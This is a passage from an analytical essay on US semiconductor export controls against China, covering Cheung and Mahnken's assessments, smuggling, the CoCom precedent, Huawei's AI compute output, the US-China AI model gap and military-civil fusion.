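The October 2022 rules look like a partial answer to this complaint. But in May 2023, in *The Decisive Decade*, Cheung and Mahnken repeated the passage about the gaping hole almost word for word. *The Decisive Decade* discusses events as recent as that February but never mentions the chip rules. Cheung and Mahnken may have thought the hole was still open, or just reused the text. Cheung does not seem to have publicly judged the rules directly, in that report or in an interview, so anyone who cites him for or against them is inferring his position from his general views.

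Those views favour controls, but with conditions. Cheung's warning in the 2023 report that techno-nationalist dependence would be in "grave doubt" applies if the United States and its partners greatly reduce or cut off technological relations with China. The break so far has been much narrower. In 2024, two years into the controls, China still spent $38 billion with the leading foreign toolmakers, and since January 2026 it has been able to apply for H200s.

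Cheung and Mahnken also thought that decoupling "would only be the opening gambit", after which the United States and China would each have to recruit partners for their own technological order. They thought the United States had a strong advantage because it had built the existing order, but they saw an opening for China in newer fields such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. They doubted that either country would find it easy to build a coalition, since both are used to putting their own technology first.

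Cheung and Mahnken also note that American controls can hinder the alliances meant to support them. Boeing developed its Ghost Bat drone in Australia, where Anduril's Australian arm also helped develop the Ghost Shark, an unmanned submarine. They say one reason for developing them in Australia was to limit the reach of American arms export rules. Those rules are separate from the chip controls, but a foreign chip company has a similar motive to avoid American parts if using them gives Washington a say over its sales.

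The record since 2022 mostly supports Cheung's complaint about institutions. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* describes how several departments, American companies and foreign governments negotiated over each set of rules. The result was more than 200 pages that everyone could accept and a full year between updates. Renting chips abroad was an openly discussed loophole by 2023, but BIS did not restrict it properly until November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written that rule or directed its writing. If the government had a dedicated institution for technology controls, that institution would presumably have written the rule itself.

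### Do controls slow China down or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that they deny China tools it can't soon replace. Their best evidence is in lithography, where no Chinese company has bought an EUV machine or yet built a commercial one. Even Lind and Mastanduno, who are sceptical of the controls, acknowledge reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese chipmakers. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, defends the policy in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also sees signs that it is working, mainly in the gap between Huawei's AI chips and Nvidia's. Both men helped make the policy, so neither is a neutral judge of it.

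The opposing argument is that the controls protect Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. A fab manager who can buy a reliable American machine has little reason to risk expensive wafers on a Chinese one, but the risk looks more acceptable if Washington might cut off the American machine or its spare parts. The Chinese supplier then gets revenue and a production line on which to find and fix its machines' faults. American companies lose sales that would have helped pay for their next generation of tools. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes "major collateral damage" to American technology leaders. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, goes further, calling the controls "in many ways actively counterproductive" and saying they risk devastating the domestic chip industry.

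There is decent evidence for this mechanism. The Chinese share of tools installed at the country's fabs rose by about ten percentage points in 2025. But Beijing had been pursuing this shift since at least 2014, so the controls can't be the only cause. Chinese fabs evidently still needed foreign machines badly, as supporters of the controls would expect, but they were able to buy $38 billion worth, so the controls aren't denying them very much.

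The two arguments are easier to reconcile when each type of tool is considered separately. In cleaning, etching and deposition, Chinese companies already had usable machines and mainly needed customers, so the threat of a cut-off probably helped them. In lithography they had nothing close to ASML's machines, and a protected market does little for a company with no competitive product. The controls seem to have sped up the switch to Chinese tools in the first three areas and held back advanced chipmaking by restricting access to lithography machines. The outcome depends more on how long lithography remains a barrier than on the total Chinese share of the tool market.

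Relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't restore China's old dependence either. Beijing itself already protects part of the market by requiring new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Private companies might well buy H200s if they could, and each sale would take some business from Huawei. But after the ZTE ban in 2018 and the on-and-off restrictions on the H20 in 2025, few Chinese officials are likely to count on American licences for supply. Much of any push the controls gave to self-reliance would therefore probably continue without them.

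### Smuggling

Chips are much easier to smuggle than the machines that make them. Several chips fit in a shoebox, whereas an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it. Lind and Mastanduno cite journalists who traced about $1 billion in Nvidia chips smuggled to China during the second Trump administration. Other reporters found restricted chips at more than a dozen organizations linked to the Chinese state. China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which is on the Entity List, obtained American processors that were openly for sale on Taobao, an online marketplace.

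Buyers often work through shell companies, which American officials say can be set up in days but may take investigators years to expose. Similarly, Huawei is reportedly building fabs under other companies' names so that it can buy American equipment indirectly. But a fab is hard to hide and the machines inside it still need servicing, so smuggling threatens the limits on chips much more than the limits on tools. The November 2026 rule was partly meant to curb smuggling, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

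### The Cold War precedent

In 2022 Cheung and Mahnken wrote that the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) and similar bodies "worked effectively in their own spheres", without discussing the evidence. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to agree on technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Cheung and Mahnken thought that dealing with China required something stronger, because its civilian and military sectors are so closely connected.

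Lind and Mastanduno examined CoCom's record and found it much less impressive. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers were trying to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. During détente, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by selling milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Philip Hanson, a leading historian of the subject, thought controls probably did slow the Soviet Union down. But Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of its backwardness to its own economy, which was bad at using the technology it acquired. For example, managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify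 both hands and three turns anticlockwise.

This makes CoCom a poor guide to China. Cheung's IDAR sequence is a method for absorbing and improving on foreign technology, which Soviet factories could not do. Lind and Mastanduno point to Chinese success in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail. Those examples show a general ability to absorb technology, although none required anything as difficult as an EUV machine.

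Allies also have more to lose. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Allied laws differ accordingly. Lind and Mastanduno found in 2025 that South Korea had passed no chip controls of its own and that no ally had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), Taiwan still did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime in June 2026, although officials were considering much stricter rules.

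Lind and Mastanduno use Cheung's work on military-civil fusion to explain why the US export control list keeps growing. If any civilian company may end up serving the armed forces, officials have no obvious point at which to stop adding names. Lind and Mastanduno share Cheung's diagnosis but advise against a formal successor to CoCom, because it would force allies to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and some might refuse. Cheung and Mahnken never explicitly called for such a successor, though a dedicated American institution would face the same reluctance from allies.

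The events of 2023 still support the case for closer coordination. CoCom's decisions had applied to all its members at once, but Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rules. Chinese fabs stocked up on lithography machines in the meantime.

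## What chip chokepoints mean for Chinese AI and military power

BIS justified the October 2022 controls on military grounds. Advanced chips supply the computing power to train and run AI models, which armed forces can use to analyse intelligence, plan operations or steer drones. Missiles, aircraft and ships also contain chips, but many of these are mature chips that China can make itself. The controls have hurt China's AI computing far more than its supply of chips for weapons.

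### How much computing power China can make

A company can link many weaker chips together to do the work of fewer strong ones. McGuire therefore argues in ChinaTalk that what matters is the quality of a country's AI chips multiplied by their quantity. On that measure, Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a longer report by the research group Epoch AI.

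Epoch AI started with memory, currently the main limit on Huawei's production. It estimated that Huawei could get enough for about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips. Half would use slower, ordinary memory. Of the rest, 430,000 would use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled supplies. Epoch AI then converted each type of chip into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, by comparing their rated processing power.

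An earlier forecast, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), covers all American chip companies and takes its range for Huawei from outside analysts. It gives its figures in B300s, a newer chip equivalent to nearly four H100s, so the figures below are approximate conversions to H100s.

| Estimate for 2026 | American output, in H100 equivalents | Huawei's output, in H100 equivalents | Huawei's output relative to American |
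|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | About 27 million (all US companies) | About 240,000 to 620,000 | 1–2% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia only) | 880,000 | Under 4% |

Huawei seems to have outperformed the earlier forecast, but partly by using up old stock. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Both estimates are based on chip specifications, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

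As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's chips themselves will matter more. That weakness comes largely from lithography, and less from design, because SMIC can't print transistors as densely as TSMC. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world and had TSMC make it. After losing access to TSMC, it made no AI chips until 2024. Huawei's case illustrates the political risk in techno-nationalist dependence, since the company could design competitive chips but relied on a foreign factory to make them.

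China also has more computing power than its own chips provide. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress put the American lead in operating AI supercomputers at about five to one, far smaller than the lead in production. It estimated that American companies would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones in 2026 if no American chips reached China. Because China produces so little itself, the ratio would fall to about 11 if smugglers diverted just 4 percent of American output.

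Many chips may already be getting past the export controls. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

### What the shortage does to Chinese AI

Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint, according to Feith. Feith wants tighter controls, but the companies' complaints are fairly credible because they undercut Beijing's promotion of domestic chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though US and Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's sales make that easier. Huawei also concedes that its supply is limited.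 HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports that the company cannot yet fully meet demand and plans hardly any exports.

DeepSeek's experience shows that the quality of Chinese chips is a problem as well as the supply. Its researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Other companies have had more success, including Zhipu, which has released a model trained on Chinese chips.

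Even so, Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the production figures suggest. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month estimate, which covers models that anyone can download. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

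Other analysts measure the gap in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. These percentages are less informative than estimates of the gap in months, because scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for every leading model. The gap also depends on which tests are used. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

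China is only months behind despite its chip shortage partly because its companies don't rely on Chinese chips alone. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies also work hard at efficiency, and some use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation closely resembles the first steps of Cheung's IDAR sequence, although he does not make the comparison. It also has the same weakness, because it works only while developers can still access the foreign model.

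American companies are now trying to stop distillation, and the November 2026 rule restricts rented computing. If both efforts work, the gap will probably widen, though perhaps slowly. Training one leading model takes only part of a country's computing power, so the shortage may do less to prevent that than to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve.

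### Chips inside weapons

Most weapons need much less advanced chips. Three weeks after the October 2022 rules, the South China Morning Post reported that analysts expected little immediate effect on the Chinese military. It compared the main processor of the American F-35 fighter to an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, made at 90 nanometres. That process is several generations older than those the new rules covered, and Tiffert judged that China could supply all the tools for it itself.

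The newspaper quoted two military commentators, Antony Wong Tong and Song Zhongping, but not Cheung. Song explained that weapons take so long to develop that their designers prefer stable chips from earlier generations, and that decades of Western arms embargoes had already forced China to make its own. Wong expected advanced civilian technology to matter more in future and urged China to speed up military-civil fusion.

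In 2017 Cheung studied how long that development took for four Chinese programmes: the J-20 stealth fighter, the J-15 carrier-based fighter, the Y-20 transport aircraft and the Type 052C/D destroyer. Each took 11 to 18 years from project start to operational deployment. Cheung and Mahnken cite the study to dispute the claim that China can sometimes field a new weapon in under seven years.

Cheung doesn't apply these timings to export controls, but they roughly imply that a weapon China began developing in October 2022 would enter service between late 2033 and 2040. The controls could affect projects already under way sooner. If designers choose the main chips about halfway through, which is an assumption and not one of Cheung's findings, a weapon that had reached that point in 2022 would enter service between about 2028 and 2031. Either way, we can learn very little about whether the controls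 are working from the ships and aircraft that China fields in 2026.

The four programmes are a small sample, and all of them eventually succeeded in producing large, complicated weapons. Small drones take much less time to develop, and engineers can upgrade the electronics of an aircraft already in service. The controls may never affect weapons that need only mature chips. The effects on AI software could appear much sooner, since an army can adopt a new model within months.

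### From commercial AI to the armed forces

Military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between the civilian and defence sectors, is one way to bring that software into the military. The best public evidence comes from procurement documents. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) summarizes a study of thousands of them by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for drone swarms that coordinate their attacks, algorithms for targeting satellites and underwater sensor networks that might track American submarines. It also wanted systems to help commanders make decisions, which Bresnick thinks may be meant to compensate for inexperienced officers.

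Many of the contracts are small and have short deadlines, so the PLA seems to be testing many ideas cheaply to see which work. The documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what it has received or can use in a war, and they leave out secret projects.

For this work, the PLA sometimes seeks American chips itself, probably through third-party distributors. Bresnick found no indication that American companies were supplying it. Two universities with close military ties have also bought servers containing restricted chips, according to a March 2026 Reuters report cited by Feith. Procurement records suggest that parts of the PLA are willing to accept the security risk of using American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that this risk would lead the PLA to avoid them.

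The PLA can also adopt commercial models trained on American chips. DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the procurement documents. Such adoption is harder to block because anyone can download an open-weight model, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. The PLA would still need advanced chips to run large models widely, but often not for computer vision, which lets a drone recognize a target. Bresnick therefore expects tighter controls to slow military AI in some areas but not others.

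In an August 2022 article that predates this evidence, Cheung and Mahnken judged that fusion had yet to make a significant impact on Chinese innovation. They wrote that Beijing seemed to hope to draw on civilian innovation as extensively as the United States within a decade or so, but that the structural barriers were high. Downloadable models avoid some of those barriers because a military laboratory can use one without setting up a joint project with its developer. The 2022 judgement now looks out of date on adoption, but there is still little public evidence that fusion has produced new military technology that works. Cole McFaul, a CSET analyst quoted on the subject in a December 2025 Taipei Times column, said "it's early days".

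The defence industry may also struggle to use what it gets. Cheung and Mahnken described several serious weaknesses in 2023, none of them about chips:

- Separate organizations handle research, testing, purchasing and production, and projects advance through slow bargaining between them. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, was apparently surprised by the J-20's first publicized test flight in 2011.
- Contracts for complex weapons can be one or two pages long and often fail to specify price, quality or schedule.
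- The military pays contractors their costs plus 5 percent, so they earn more by spending more.
- Many internal management systems run on isolated networks, which makes coordination difficult.
- Corruption has reached senior executives. In 2019 a court sentenced the general manager of a state shipbuilder to 12 years in prison.

The isolated networks are an especially awkward problem for AI that is supposed to combine information from many sources. But some of this evidence was already old in 2023, because Cheung and Mahnken relied on a 2014 RAND study for the section and a 2011 interview for the very short contracts. The small, quick AI contracts may be a way around the old procurement system, although many small trials could easily leave the PLA with tools that don't work together.

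### The 2023 net assessment

Cheung and Mahnken ended their 2023 report by comparing the American and Chinese systems on five factors. The last column below is not part of their assessment.

| Factor | Ahead in 2023 | Their main reasons | How far it depends on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of threat | China | China mobilized against the United States from the late 1990s; Washington responded only in the late 2010s | Very little, though the controls give China another reason to feel threatened |
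| Leadership and coordination | Even | The American system suits routine development; the Chinese one suits rapid catch-up and risky new technology | Partly, because chipmaking improves through years of small steps |
| Governance | United States | American rules reward companies; Chinese ones rely on orders, penalties and crackdowns | Little |
| Public-private partnership and civil-military integration | United States | The American model is mature, "if aging"; China's is "still in its infancy" | Partly, because private AI companies need advanced chips |
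| Global engagement | United States | It dominates the global technology order; China still relies heavily on foreign technology | Heavily |

They concluded that the United States was better organized for a long competition but had limited time to fix its flaws. They did not weight the factors, so the American lead in three of the five does not show how far ahead the United States is. They also assessed how each system is organized rather than what it produces. Computing power, now probably the clearest American advantage, is not one of the factors.

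The judgement on public-private partnership has held up least well. Cheung and Mahnken expected Chinese private companies to remain in "a secondary supporting role for the long term". But private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now build some of China's best AI models, and the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's. The United States may still be ahead, but the score overstates its position. The same report says the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.6 percent, and that American officials often keep the defence industry at arm's length.

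Cheung and Mahnken thought in 2023 that the United States had "finally woken up" to the threat, and four years of chip controls suggest they were right. Their praise for American governance is harder to reconcile with Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200 chips, which companies can't easily plan around. China's system still has the problems they described, so the American lead has probably shrunk rather than disappeared.

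Of Cheung and Mahnken's judgements, the one on global engagement has held up best, and it depends most on chips. They expected the international system to have an outsized influence on US-China competition, and thought the United States needed to do "much better" at working with foreign partners. The US lead in chips depends on those partners continuing to cooperate. Nvidia can rely on foreign factories, lithography machines and memory, while Huawei has to find Chinese replacements for almost all of them.
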